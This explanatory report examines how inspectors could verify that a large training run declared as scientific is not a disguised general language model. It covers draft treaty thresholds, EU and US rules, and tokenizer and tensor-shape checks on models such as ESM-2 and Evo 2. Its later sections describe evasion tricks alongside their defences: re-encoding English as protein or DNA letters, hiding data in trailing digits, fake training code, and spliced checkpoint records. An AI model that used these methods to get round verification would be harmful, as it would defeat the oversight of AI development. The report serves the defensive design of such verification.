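# Judging from a model's architecture, tokenizer, inputs and outputs whether it was trained on scientific data

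## The exemption claim and the parts of a model that bear on it

Scientists train neural networks on many kinds of data besides language, including protein and DNA sequences and decades of temperature and pressure readings. A few of these training runs use as much computing as training a large language model did some years ago. Proposals to cap or halt large AI training runs could therefore cover them, although the proposals aim at general systems that can write, reason and plan. The obvious remedy is to exempt narrow scientific models. Someone then has to check that exempted models qualify, since a developer barred from training a large language model has much to gain by calling the run a protein model.

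A *declared run* is a training run whose developer has stated its purpose and data to an authority. In this report, the stated purpose is scientific. An inspector could test the declaration by reading the training data, but there may be a trillion units of it, and examining the model is quicker. Every neural network takes inputs and produces outputs in certain forms, and its developer fixes the input form before training starts. A model's *signature* is the set of features of its inputs, outputs and architecture that point to a kind of data. The inspector has to decide whether the signature fits the declaration, and how much a good fit proves.

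### Where an exemption would come from

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that already contains a clause that could serve this purpose. It sets out fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft was published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

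The draft measures training runs in floating-point operations, or FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps. Article IV divides runs by size:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to do that much arithmetic.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must report the run beforehand and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would also have access to code, data and saved copies of the model.
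- Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans the run. For further training of models that existed before the treaty, the ban starts at 10^23.

Paragraph 4 of the same article lets the coalition's technical body authorise carve-outs, which can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under oversight or create a presumption of approval for a run in the middle band. The paragraph lists safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe" by the body's Director-General, but does not mention science. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, Article VIII expressly permits narrow applications such as scientific discovery, but that article restricts research topics, while Article IV covers the size of training runs. A weather or protein run above 10^24 FLOP would therefore need the Director-General to judge it safe, and either the United States or China could veto the decision.

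Real models come close to these limits. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, covers nearly a hundred models of proteins, DNA and RNA. The largest was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model that Tsinghua University and the company BioMap trained in 2023. It has 100 billion weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and was trained on a trillion amino acids. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per unit of data, which gives 6 × 10^11 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and matches Epoch AI's figure. Under the MIRI draft, such a run would need approval and would be 60 per cent of the banned size. Several other biological models had reached 10^22 FLOP or more, and the amount of computing used to train models in the field had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. On that trend, the next model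 to set a record would have exceeded the banned size.

None of this is law. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and they offer the text as an example for negotiators to change. As of October 2026, the governments of the United States and China had refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes current practice as letting the companies race ahead and trusting them to slow down. So neither country has a cap from which a scientific run could claim exemption. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers argued for a ten-year pause in which factories would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making chips that can only run existing ones. Members of that group suggest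 internationally governed "scientific preserves" for training-capable chips in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Like the inspector, whoever governed such a preserve would have to check that the work inside it was science.

### Two official texts that sort models by output or by data

Even without a cap, officials have already had to distinguish scientific models from others, and they have set the boundary in two different places.

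The European Union classifies AI models partly by their outputs. Its AI Act requires companies that provide "general-purpose AI models" to, among other things, prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act defines these models by their "significant generality", which gives developers nothing to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add an indicative test. The model must have been trained using more than 10^23 FLOP, and it must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Language may be written or spoken, and computer code counts as text. The Commission justifies this choice by arguing that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output allows such a wide range of tasks.

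The Commission gives the example of a model trained specifically on weather patterns or physical systems with 10^24 FLOP. The model falls outside the definition, despite using ten times the threshold amount of computing, because it cannot generate language, images or video. If it can also do only a narrow set of tasks, the Commission treats that as confirmation. The exemption removes obligations to document and disclose, a much smaller benefit than permission to run the model at all. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the test is "not an absolute rule", and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

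For a little over a year, the United States had reporting rules for AI models that depended partly on their training data. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Both thresholds were provisional until the Secretary of Commerce set new ones. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).

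A scientific label worked against the developer under that order because officials worried about biological weapons. A developer who wanted to avoid reporting had a reason to mix text into a biological training run until the data was no longer mainly biological. A treaty exemption would reverse the incentive, giving developers a reason to pass text off as biology. This matters to an inspector who borrows definitions from the American order, because its drafters were guarding against developers who disguised biological runs.

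The order's weak point was the word "primarily". By Epoch AI's calculation, public databases held roughly 7 billion protein sequences averaging 200 amino acids each, which comes to 1.4 trillion units of data at one unit per amino acid. A general model trained with 10^25 FLOP would typically use around 10 trillion units. Its developer could include every known protein, and biology would still make up only about 14 per cent of the data. The model would be under the general threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and the biological threshold would not apply to it. Epoch AI warned that such a model might match or exceed the smaller, purely biological models that had to report.

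That model was hypothetical, and Epoch AI did not test what one like it could do. It also gave a less extreme real example, Galactica-120B, a 2022 language model that took more than 10^23 operations to train. Its data included the biological databases UniProt and RefSeq, but most of it was text, so Epoch AI thought the lower threshold probably did not apply. To apply a rule that depends on the proportions of a dataset, someone has to measure the data, because the model's design does not reveal those proportions.

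### How a protein enters and leaves a model

A protein fragment five amino acids long can illustrate what the design does reveal. Biologists write the fragment as MKTAY, with one letter for each amino acid. A neural network does arithmetic, so the letters have to become numbers.

A small program called the *tokenizer* does this before the data reach the network. It cuts the string into *tokens*, the units of a sequence, and looks up each one in the *vocabulary*, the fixed list of tokens that the model accepts. Nearly all proteins consist of 20 common amino acids. A vocabulary can number their letters from 1 to 20 in alphabetical order and add five service entries for things such as the start and end of a sequence or a letter hidden from the model, which makes 25 entries in all. MKTAY then becomes 11, 9, 17, 1, 20.

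Each of these numbers serves only to pick out a row of the *embedding matrix*, a table of weights with one row for every entry in the vocabulary. If each row holds 1,024 numbers, the table has 25 × 1,024 = 25,600 weights, and the fragment enters the network as five rows of 1,024 numbers. The rows start out random and change during training, and amino acids with similar roles in proteins tend to end up with similar rows.

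The five rows then pass through the *backbone*, the stack of layers that holds most of the weights. Each layer mixes the rows with one another, transforms them, and outputs five rows of the same width. Nothing in the backbone is specific to amino acids. The most common design is the transformer. A transformer layer of this width has about 12 × 1,024² weights, or 12.6 million, so 24 layers have about 302 million.

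The *output head* turns the result into a prediction. In a protein model, it multiplies a row by one more table of weights to get 25 scores, one for each vocabulary entry. A standard formula then converts the scores into probabilities.

The *loss* measures how wrong those probabilities are. If the model has received MKTA and gives the correct fifth letter, Y, a probability of one quarter, the loss is −log₂(1/4), or 2 bits. An untrained model that gives all 20 amino acids equal probability has a loss of log₂ 20, about 4.32 bits. The average loss over many letters is called *bits per symbol*, and it measures the information the model still lacks about each next symbol. (Training software usually logs this average in natural logarithms; dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.) Many protein models predict hidden letters in the middle of a sequence instead of the next letter, and the loss for each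 hidden letter is calculated in the same way. The training program repeatedly makes small adjustments to all the weights to reduce the loss. From time to time it saves a copy of the weights, called a *checkpoint*.

A language model can have exactly the same middle layers but differs at its input and output ends. Its tokenizer usually cuts text into *subword tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words that average four to five bytes of English, and its vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries or more. *Byte-level models* instead use the 256 possible values of a single byte as tokens. Since every digital file consists of bytes, a byte-level model accepts any file, and an inspector can learn almost nothing from its vocabulary.

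### How a temperature grid enters and leaves a model

Weather data need no vocabulary, because they are numbers already. Take six temperatures in kelvin on a grid of two rows and three columns:

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 279.5 | 278.4 | 276.8 |
| South | 284.1 | 283.0 | 281.2 |

The developer first rescales the readings so that they cluster around zero. With a long-run average of 280 and a typical spread of 10, the south-western value becomes 0.41 and the north-eastern one becomes −0.32. The whole grid forms one *input channel*, a single measured quantity supplied at every point. Air pressure on the same grid would be a second channel, and temperature at a higher altitude would be a third.

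The input layer has one row of learned weights per channel and multiplies each value by its channel's row to produce 1,024 numbers for each grid point. Working weather models usually merge neighbouring points into blocks first, which makes the layer larger but follows the same principle. The data then pass through a backbone that may be the same as the protein model's. The output head reduces each row of 1,024 numbers to one number per channel, such as the temperature at that point six hours later. The loss is typically the squared error, so a forecast of 283.5 where the thermometer showed 284.1 is off by 0.6 and contributes 0.36 to the average. The model does not output probabilities over a list of symbols, so its loss is not measured in bits per symbol.

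Here is how the two examples compare with a language model of the same width and depth. The language model's vocabulary of 100,000 is a round number used for illustration.

| | Protein model | Temperature model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input at one position | one of 25 tokens | one number | one of 100,000 tokens |
| Weights in the input layer | 25,600 | 1,024 | 102.4 million |
| Weights in the backbone | 302 million | 302 million | 302 million |
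| Output at one position | 25 scores | one number | 100,000 scores |
| Usual loss | bits per symbol | squared error | bits per symbol |

The input and output rows contain almost everything an inspector can learn about the kind of data. The backbone row is the same throughout, which matches real models. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's GPT models and Google DeepMind's Gemini use the transformer architecture, as do xTrimoPGLM-100B and Nucleotide Transformer, a DNA model. A developer who cites a transformer architecture as proof that a run is scientific has therefore given very little evidence.

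The informative parts of a model are also the small ones. In the protein model, the embedding matrix has less than 0.01% as many weights as the backbone. A developer could replace a model's input and output layers, and although the new layers would need some training before the model worked well, they would add almost nothing to its size. Input and output layers designed for proteins therefore do not prove that the backbone of a finished checkpoint had them for the whole training run.

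### Accepting data, training on it and being able to use it

An exemption claim conflates what a model can accept, what its developer trained it on, and what it can do. The official texts use different properties. The American order's test depended on training data. The European test is based first on the form of the output, with exceptions that include or exclude models according to what they can competently do. A model's signature is direct evidence only of what it can accept and put out. Its training data and abilities have to be inferred, and the inference can fail at either step.

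The inputs a model accepts don't establish what it was trained on, because a vocabulary restricts symbols but not their meaning. The English word MATTER consists entirely of amino-acid letters, so a protein tokenizer will read it as methionine, alanine, threonine, threonine, glutamic acid and arginine, and the model will process it like any other short chain. Ordinary prose soon runs into letters such as B, O and U, which stand for none of the 20 common amino acids, but a developer could get around this with a simple code. Two amino-acid letters in a row allow 20 × 20 = 400 combinations, more than enough for the 256 values of a byte, so any file can be written as a string of amino acids. Writing data of one kind in the symbols or fields of another is called *re-encoding*. It also works for grids, since a byte can be written as a temperature value. Conversely, a model may have thousands of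 English words in its vocabulary without having been trained on any of them.

A model's abilities are harder still to infer from its output head, as three examples from the European Commission show. A model that transcribes speech, trained with 10^24 FLOP, outputs text and so meets the indicative test, but the Commission does not count it as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. Another model generates sound effects and can produce speech, but the speech does not stay coherent over a brief conversation. A third was trained on natural language with only 10^22 FLOP and cannot do a wide range of tasks. In each case, an inspector who looked only at the output head would find words or speech and overestimate the model, so judging its abilities requires testing it.

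For a declared run, this makes a mismatch more informative than a match. A 25-entry vocabulary rules out English in the form a language model would normally receive, but the data could still be encoded English. A vocabulary of 100,000 English word pieces contradicts a declaration that the run is protein-only. That mismatch still does not show bad faith, because some researchers build protein tools on top of language models. Llama-molinst-protein-7b, one of the models in Epoch AI's collection, is a general language model further trained on written instructions about proteins, so its vocabulary is full of English.

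## What to request from the developer and how to read it

A developer who claims a scientific exemption is claiming that the training run contains no general text, and a negative claim like this is hard to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, observes that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving it lacks one may take a lot of evidence of various kinds. According to the report, verification in practice usually starts with declarations, which inspectors check while searching for omissions. The same method suits a single training run. The developer explains every part of the model and every source of data, and the inspector investigates anything left unexplained.

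### The items

Software stores a trained model as a set of *tensors*, blocks of numbers that each have a name and a shape. The embedding matrix is one tensor, and its shape is the vocabulary size by the *width*, the length of each row. A *configuration* is a short file of settings, such as the width and the number of layers, from which a program can build the model. *Preprocessing code* prepares the raw files for the tokenizer. A *batch* is the group of examples the model processes in one training step.

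| Item to request | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the name and shape of every tensor | The size of the input and output layers, and any extra parts | Which data trained them |
| Configuration | The design the developer declares | Whether the run used it |
| Tokenizer files | The symbols in the vocabulary | What happened to the data earlier |
| Preprocessing code | Each conversion between raw file and tokenizer | Whether this code ran, and who made the raw files |
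| Training code and loss function | What the model learns to predict, and which tensors training changes | Whether this code ran, and on which data |
| Checkpoints from the first step on | Whether the weights began as random numbers and then changed as the code predicts | What the data meant |
| Batches captured as they enter the model | The numbers on which the model trained | What those numbers encode |

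The inspector also needs to be able to open any raw data file.

Existing proposals would require most of this. Under Article IV of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the report on a run above 10^22 FLOP must include all training code, all training data and an estimate of the computing to be used. The coalition's technical body can also demand checkpoints, including the final model. The article does not mention captured batches, but it allows the technical body to monitor runs and leaves the details to an unwritten annex. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed, proposes that developers declare weights, data, training code and intermediate results of the computation. Captured batches would count as intermediate results.

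### Reading the tensor shapes

The list of names and shapes is a good place to start because it is only a few hundred lines long, even when the weights fill many disks. ESM-2, a family of protein models from Meta, is a useful example of what an inspector can work out from the list. Hugging Face's *ESM-2*, the download page for one of these models, lists 33 layers and 650 million weights.

Each layer of a standard transformer has four width-by-width matrices, which mix information between positions, and two matrices of width by four times the width, which transform each position separately. The number of weights per layer is therefore 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 times the width squared. Dividing 650 million by 33 × 12 gives about 1.64 million, whose square root is 1,281. The true width is 1,280, and 33 layers of that width have 648.8 million weights. The small remainder should consist of the embedding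 matrix, the output head and minor items such as scaling factors, and an inspector with the exact count can account for all of it.

ESM-2's vocabulary also has 33 entries, so its embedding matrix has 33 × 1,280 = 42,240 weights, or 0.0065 per cent of the model. A language model with the same layers and a vocabulary of 100,000 would have 128 million embedding weights, about 16 per cent of its total.

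The embedding matrix's share of the weights is smaller in very large language models, because the backbone grows with the square of the width while the embedding matrix grows only in proportion to it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, has 201,088 vocabulary entries and a width of 2,880, which gives 579 million embedding weights, or 0.5 per cent of roughly 117 billion. This is still more than 70 times the share in ESM-2, but a large enough backbone could make the percentage misleading. The number of rows, 33 in ESM-2 and 201,088 in gpt-oss-120b, is a better guide because it doesn't depend on the size of the backbone.

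Next, the inspector should ask why each tensor on the list is there. Many extra tensors have legitimate uses. Some protein models, for example, have a small one for predicting which amino acids touch when the protein folds. For any tensor that the declared task does not obviously need, the developer should be able to point to the line of code that creates it, the data that reach it and the part of the loss that trains it. The developer should have a very good explanation for a tensor with 100,000 rows in a model declared as protein-only.

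A developer could also leave an awkward tensor out of the file. There are two cheap checks for this:

- Build the model from the submitted code, load the submitted weights, and have the software report any tensor that is missing or left over. Then run a captured batch through the model and compare the loss with the one in the training log.
- Compare the weights with the saved state of the *optimiser*, the part of the training program that adjusts them. Most optimisers keep running averages for every weight they change, so a tensor that appears in the optimiser's state but not in the weights file was part of the training run.

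### Tracing a record from the disk to the loss

Shapes describe the model's openings. To find out what went through them, the inspector has to follow actual data. For a protein model that predicts hidden letters, the trace goes like this:

1. Pick a protein at random from the raw files and compare it with the entry in the public database from which the developer says it came.
2. Run the preprocessing code on it, saving the result after every conversion. Long proteins may be shorter afterwards, but the letters should be the same.
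3. Run the tokenizer. Each letter should become the number that the declared vocabulary gives it.
4. Find those numbers in the batch captured at the training step where the developer's records place this protein.
5. Follow the batch into the first layer. Each number should pick out a row of the declared embedding matrix, and no other data should enter the model by another route.
6. At the output end, find the correct answers against which the code scores the predictions. They should be the hidden letters of the same protein. If they come from another file, that file needs its own trace, since a model can take in proteins and still learn to put out something else.
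7. Add up the terms of the loss. Each needs a purpose, and the total should match the training log.

The inspector should then work backwards by picking captured batches at random, turning the numbers back into letters and finding the source of each sequence on the disk. The forward trace can only test files that the developer has disclosed, so this step can turn up data from elsewhere that the forward trace would miss.

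A modest sample of batches is enough if the inspector picks it. If 5 per cent of the batches contain undeclared data, 60 chosen at random have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If 1 per cent do, the inspector needs about 300 for the same chance. These odds hold only if the inspector recognises the undeclared data, which is doubtful if the developer has disguised it.

Sequence data is small enough that the developer can keep every batch and let the inspector choose among them later. A trillion amino acids at one byte each fill about a terabyte. Recording all the traffic between the chips would take far more storage. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap on it would fill a one-terabyte disk every 0.1 to 10 seconds.

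The data should be recorded immediately before the embedding lookup, after all the conversions, rather than as they enter the computing cluster. Baker and colleagues warn that innocuous-looking inputs can carry the real training data in encoded form, and that a program can generate further data inside the cluster.

### Why the configuration proves little

The configuration is the easiest item to read, but it is also the one a reader is most likely to overrate. The Hugging Face page shows short commands that load ESM-2 and its tokenizer by name, and standard code can build a model of this kind from its configuration. People who work with published models therefore get used to treating the configuration as an accurate description. But in a private training run, the developer writes the program and can make it ignore the configuration or do other things first.

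Agreement between the configuration, code and shapes shows that the files describe the same model, but not what data the model was trained on. A developer could re-encode English prose as amino-acid letters and pass the result to an ordinary protein tokenizer. The configuration would give a vocabulary of 33, the embedding matrix would have 33 rows and the tokenizer files would be the standard ones, even though the model was training on English. The check is still worthwhile because a careless developer will fail it, and a mismatch can point to what is hidden.

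If the conversion is in the preprocessing code, a reader might find it. But the developer could also do it months earlier and store the output as "protein" files, so that none of the submitted code would show it. The inspector then has to establish where the raw files came from. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer show where randomly chosen data appear in a large public dataset, or name the third party that supplied them. They note that whoever creates a public dataset can still hide a message in it. Accepting only old datasets would help, but it would reduce the model's performance somewhat.

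Custom code can also hide inside the training program. In one attack that Baker and colleagues describe, the program pretends to train but actually overwrites the weights with finished values stored in the "data". A developer could use this trick to produce a protein-training record for weights that came from text. Their proposed defence is to make the developer divide the code into separate functions:

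- The forward pass and loss function take a batch and the weights and return the loss.
- The gradient function works out how each weight should change to reduce that loss.
- The update rule applies the change, using a formula short enough to fit in, say, 10,000 characters of code.

The inspector supplies the program that connects the functions and runs each one in isolation, with access only to the data it needs. The inspector can also replace the gradient function with one known to be correct. These steps stop finished weights from going straight from the data into the model, so the inspector can concentrate on the forward pass, which leaves the most room for tricks. The forward pass deserves attention in declared scientific runs anyway, because a conversion there would happen after the batches were captured. Code split into functions this way may be slow, so the developer may also have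 to submit a fast version, and the inspector has to check that both give nearly the same results.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead controls custom code through a list of approved methods, the AI Technique Whitelist, which the coalition's technical body maintains. A run above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on the list, and inspectors must check the training code against it before they approve the run. The draft defines methods to include architectures, training algorithms, data curation and "tokenizer methods", so an unusual tokenizer would need approval, and arguably so would an unusual conversion step. But the whitelist is meant to keep new AI techniques out of permitted runs, and it does not restrict what the data are about. If byte-level tokenizers were on the list, as seems likely for such a common technique, a run that used one would pass this check whether the bytes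 encoded DNA or novels.

### How much access the inspector has

With only the developer's files, an inspector can do all the arithmetic above and test whether the files are consistent, but cannot tell whether they belong to the declared run. Random numbers in tensors of the right shape would pass the shape check, and a real protein model from another project would pass nearly every check. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) identify the same problem in safety testing, where one of the main difficulties is making sure that the tested model is the right one. They propose confirming that the code and weights under test are the same as those in training or in use. This can be done with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. A developer who hands over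 the hash of every checkpoint and batch as training proceeds cannot substitute other files afterwards without being detected.

With supervised access to the weights, code and data, the inspector can rerun part of the training. In the procedure Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, retrains from the earlier one on the batches the developer recorded between them, and checks whether the result is close to the later one. An exact match is unlikely because hardware introduces small random differences, but in some experiments these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

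A developer might still fabricate the whole record, for instance by joining parts of two different runs. Random reruns would probably miss the join, so the inspector should look for sudden jumps in the weights across the entire series. The inspector can also require the initial weights and the order of the data to be verifiably random, which rules out attacks that depend on choosing either carefully. And since models tend to memorise recent training data, each checkpoint should do unusually well on its most recent batches. Baker and colleagues caution that these methods have had only limited testing and that someone may find new attacks. Early checkpoints can also show whether a supposedly new model began as a language model.

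An inspector who is present during training can see which program starts, choose batches before the developer knows which ones will be examined, and ask about changes as they happen. Scher and colleagues require inspectors to be at the facility when they approve a run and let them demand modifications first, but Article IV does not require them to stay during training. Instead, the technical body approves a set of small changes to the procedure in advance, and the developer must report each one it makes.

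Even inspectors who are constantly present at a training run cannot tell whether the developer is training something else on chips at another site. They may also not fully understand the data they see. Harack and colleagues consider a data centre in which the inspecting side can examine everything that goes in or out, and warn that it still "won't know its full meaning". For example, information could be hidden in the last digits of numbers, where it would look like noise. Information could be hidden this way in a weather model's inputs, which include many numbers whose last digits look like noise.

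### What the developer stands to lose

Every item on the list reveals something the developer may want to keep secret. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, and find that it is worst when an inspection reveals sensitive information unrelated to the agreement. They give the example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective inspections would have meant collecting information about the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets. Many companies with a reason to train protein models belong to that industry.

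Scher and colleagues favor inspection. Staff of the technical body get access to all the data, under supervision and with a log of what they open, and there must be protections against copying. Inspectors may not take data or storage devices out of the facility. These rules are meant to protect health records, classified data and trade secrets, among other things. If the developer does not give sufficient access, the technical body can refuse to allow the run.

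Baker and colleagues would prefer to have machines examine the confidential information. They propose computing clusters whose security both sides can check. A cluster could take in a lot of information but release only a little, such as a verdict of compliant or non-compliant. They also discuss Confidential Computing, a feature of some recent AI chips that runs a program agreed in advance without exposing either side's data, but they expect that attackers could break current versions.

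Harack and colleagues compare automated checks with human assessors. The inspecting side has more reason to trust human assessors, who can notice things that no test anticipated, but the developer has more to fear from them because nobody can wipe their memories afterwards. Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors work in a controlled building and send out only a yes or no for each judgement, and perhaps that they be banned for some years from working at leading AI companies. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine sensitive source code in tightly controlled premises.

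Harack and colleagues doubt that a person reading a training set of up to petabytes would see anything that software had missed, but they think people can usefully examine smaller objects. This suggests having people read the configuration, the tokenizer files, the list of shapes and most preprocessing code, which they can do in full without learning anything that would let a competitor rebuild the model. Software should search the weights, raw data and batches, which are too large to read. The training code is harder to assign because it is short enough for a person to read and the inspector badly needs it, but it may also contain the developer's most valuable ideas.

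Most of the technology for automated checking does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches in their report need years of research and development, and they call the shared computing facility needed for rerunning training "a tall order". Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology in the meantime. For a training run declared as scientific, that would mean sending people to the developer's premises to read the code and choose the batches.

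## Vocabularies of protein, DNA, molecule and cell models

An inspector can get the number of rows in the embedding matrix from the list of tensor shapes, and what each row stands for from the tokenizer files. To interpret either, the inspector has to know what undisguised scientific vocabularies look like. They range from nine entries in some DNA models to about 156,000 in another, so no single size marks a model as scientific.

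The table compares common designs. A program builds a "learned" vocabulary from sample data by joining symbols that often occur side by side.

| Model | Data | Vocabulary size | How the size arises | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | Proteins | 33 | 27 sequence symbols and 6 service tokens | J, lower case, digits, spaces, most punctuation |
| ESMC | Proteins | 64 | The same layout of 33, plus spare rows | Much the same as ESM-2 |
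| ProtGPT2 | Proteins | Tens of thousands | Learned; the developer picks the size | Most English words as single tokens |
| DNABERT | DNA | 4,101 | 4^6 groups of six nucleotides and 5 service tokens | Any letter except A, C, G and T |
| DNABERT-2 | DNA | 4,096 | Learned; the developers compared eight sizes | Any character absent from its DNA data |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 512 | 256 byte values and as many spare rows | Nothing: it takes any file |
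| Carbon-3B | DNA | About 156,000 | 4,096 groups of six nucleotides, an English vocabulary and some tags | Nothing in ordinary text |
| Models of chemical strings | Molecules | Dozens to a few thousand | Symbols for atoms, bonds, branches and rings | Most words |
| Geneformer and similar models | Cells | Roughly 20,000 or more | One entry per gene | Anything except a gene on the list |

### The letters in a protein model

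Meta's *constants.py*, a code file from the ESM family, lists the 27 sequence symbols. Twenty are the letters of the common amino acids. Five more are U and O for two unusual amino acids, B and Z for pairs that laboratory methods can confuse, and X for an unknown amino acid. The last two are the full stop and the hyphen, which biologists use for gaps when they line up related proteins. Six service tokens bring the total to 33: the start of a sequence, its end, padding, an unknown symbol, a hidden letter and one filler.

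ESM-2's vocabulary includes every Latin letter except J, so it can represent English text with only small changes. For example, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which contains every letter of the alphabet, becomes THE-QUICK-BROWN-FOX-IUMPS-OVER-THE-LAZY-DOG, with capitals throughout, hyphens for spaces and I for J. Each of these characters has its own entry in the vocabulary. Text written this way loses its lower case, digits and commas, but anyone can still read it, and the developer doesn't have to invent a code.

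Counting the letters in one captured batch would be enough to catch this crude version, because B, O, U, X and Z make up about 12 per cent of English and far less than 1 per cent of a protein database. A developer who wanted to avoid detection this way would have to re-encode the text in the letters for the 20 common amino acids.

Hugging Face's *ESMC* documents ESM Cambrian, a newer family of protein models released by BioHub. Its configuration gives a vocabulary of 64, nearly twice that of ESM-2. In the documentation, the tokenizer numbers the 20 common amino acids in the same order as Meta's list, from 4 for L to 23 for C. The fragment MKTAY becomes 20, 15, 11, 5, 19, with a 0 before it for the start and a 2 after it for the end. The token for a hidden letter is number 32, so the layout again has 33 places, counting from 0. One place is for a vertical bar that separates the chains of a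 protein with several parts.

That leaves 31 rows without a declared symbol. Spare rows are common, because chips multiply matrices faster when the dimensions are round numbers in binary, such as 64. But 31 rows could also hold all 26 letters of the alphabet, so the inspector has to find out from the weights whether training ever used them.

### DNA in groups of six

DNA has four letters, so its simplest vocabulary is tiny. *TRAFICA*, a paper on predicting how strongly certain proteins bind to DNA, describes a nine-entry vocabulary of four nucleotides and five service tokens. Such a small vocabulary produces very long sequences, so many developers group the letters. One version of DNABERT, an early DNA language model, has an entry for each of the 4^6 = 4,096 possible groups of six nucleotides. Its five service tokens, which Sanabria, Hirsch and Poetsch (2023) list in *Distinguishing word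 identity and sequence context in DNA language models*, bring the total to 4,101. A model described in *A foundational large language model for edible plant genomes* uses the same 4,096 groups and adds the letter N for nucleotides that the sequencing machine could not identify.

A complete table of this kind is good evidence of a very small alphabet. *Tokenization with Character Resolution* (Li and von Werra, 2025) points out that the same scheme is unworkable for ordinary language. With 26 letters, there would be 26^6 groups of six, about 309 million. A table built only from A, C, G and T can't encode English text either, because English uses other letters.

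If the groups overlap, an inspector can detect text that a developer has encoded directly as tokens. In DNABERT, each token starts one letter after the previous one and repeats five of its six letters. After ACGTAC, the next token must begin with CGTAC, so only four of the 4,096 tokens can follow. The inspector can check any captured batch for this pattern, which directly encoded text would break almost immediately. When the groups don't overlap, as in the plant model, any token can follow any other, so each can carry 12 bits, or one and a half bytes, of ordinary text.

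### DNA in bytes

Evo 2 is a family of DNA models from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners. Its tokenizer reads single bytes. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that the largest version has 40 billion weights and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. They estimate that training took 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the threshold at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban a training run, so Evo 2 would need an exemption.

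In NVIDIA's software for training Evo 2, *Config* sets the default tokenizer to "Byte-Level" and the vocabulary size to 512. Helical's *evo 2 config*, from a separate software library, also sets the vocabulary size to 512. NVIDIA's software stores the prepared data as 8-bit numbers, which have only 256 possible values, so data in this format can't use the upper half of the vocabulary.

The lower half of the vocabulary can represent any text. The code in NVIDIA's *Tokenizer* converts whatever string it receives into numbers. It can reject a sequence that is too long or drop an empty one, but it doesn't check whether the string is DNA. It also has an optional step for repairing garbled Unicode text, which a file of nucleotides never needs. The word MATTER, which a protein tokenizer would treat as six amino acids, becomes the byte values 77, 65, 84, 84, 69 and 82.

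The training data used few of these values, though more than the four DNA letters. For the first 3 trillion tokens, Brixi and colleagues wrote repetitive stretches of DNA in lower case to help the model tell them apart from the rest. They joined separate pieces of a genome with an at sign and a hash sign. Later in training, they also inserted tags that give an organism's classification as words in capital letters. The tag for the gut bacterium *E. coli* runs from BACTERIA down to ESCHERICHIA and is 126 characters long. In bacterial genomes a tag appears about every 131,000 letters, so tags make up roughly 0.1 per cent of the data.

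An inspector who searched Evo 2's batches for words would therefore find some harmless tags, and could check them against the published method. The tags should appear at regular intervals in the bacterial genomes and at the start of each sequence from one virus collection. The training code excludes them from the loss, so the model does not learn to generate them. Words that appear elsewhere or count towards the loss would need another explanation.

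Even within biology, a tokenizer that accepts any DNA sequence reveals little about which sequences a model was trained on. Evo 2's tokenizer encodes the genome of a human virus like any other DNA. But Brixi and colleagues left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of the training data because they were worried about misuse, and the model predicts the genomes of these viruses poorly.

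Carbon-3B, a 2026 DNA model from Hugging Face and two research partners, was trained on DNA and RNA, though on paper it looks much more like a general language model than Evo 2 does. According to Hugging Face's *Carbon-3B*, its vocabulary of about 156,000 entries combines groups of six nucleotides with the vocabulary of Qwen3, a general language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. About 97 per cent of the entries are word pieces. At 3,072 weights per entry, the embedding matrix has some 480 million weights, about 16 per cent of the model, which is a normal share for a language model of this size. The developers included the English entries because they want to train later versions on English text as well as DNA and RNA.

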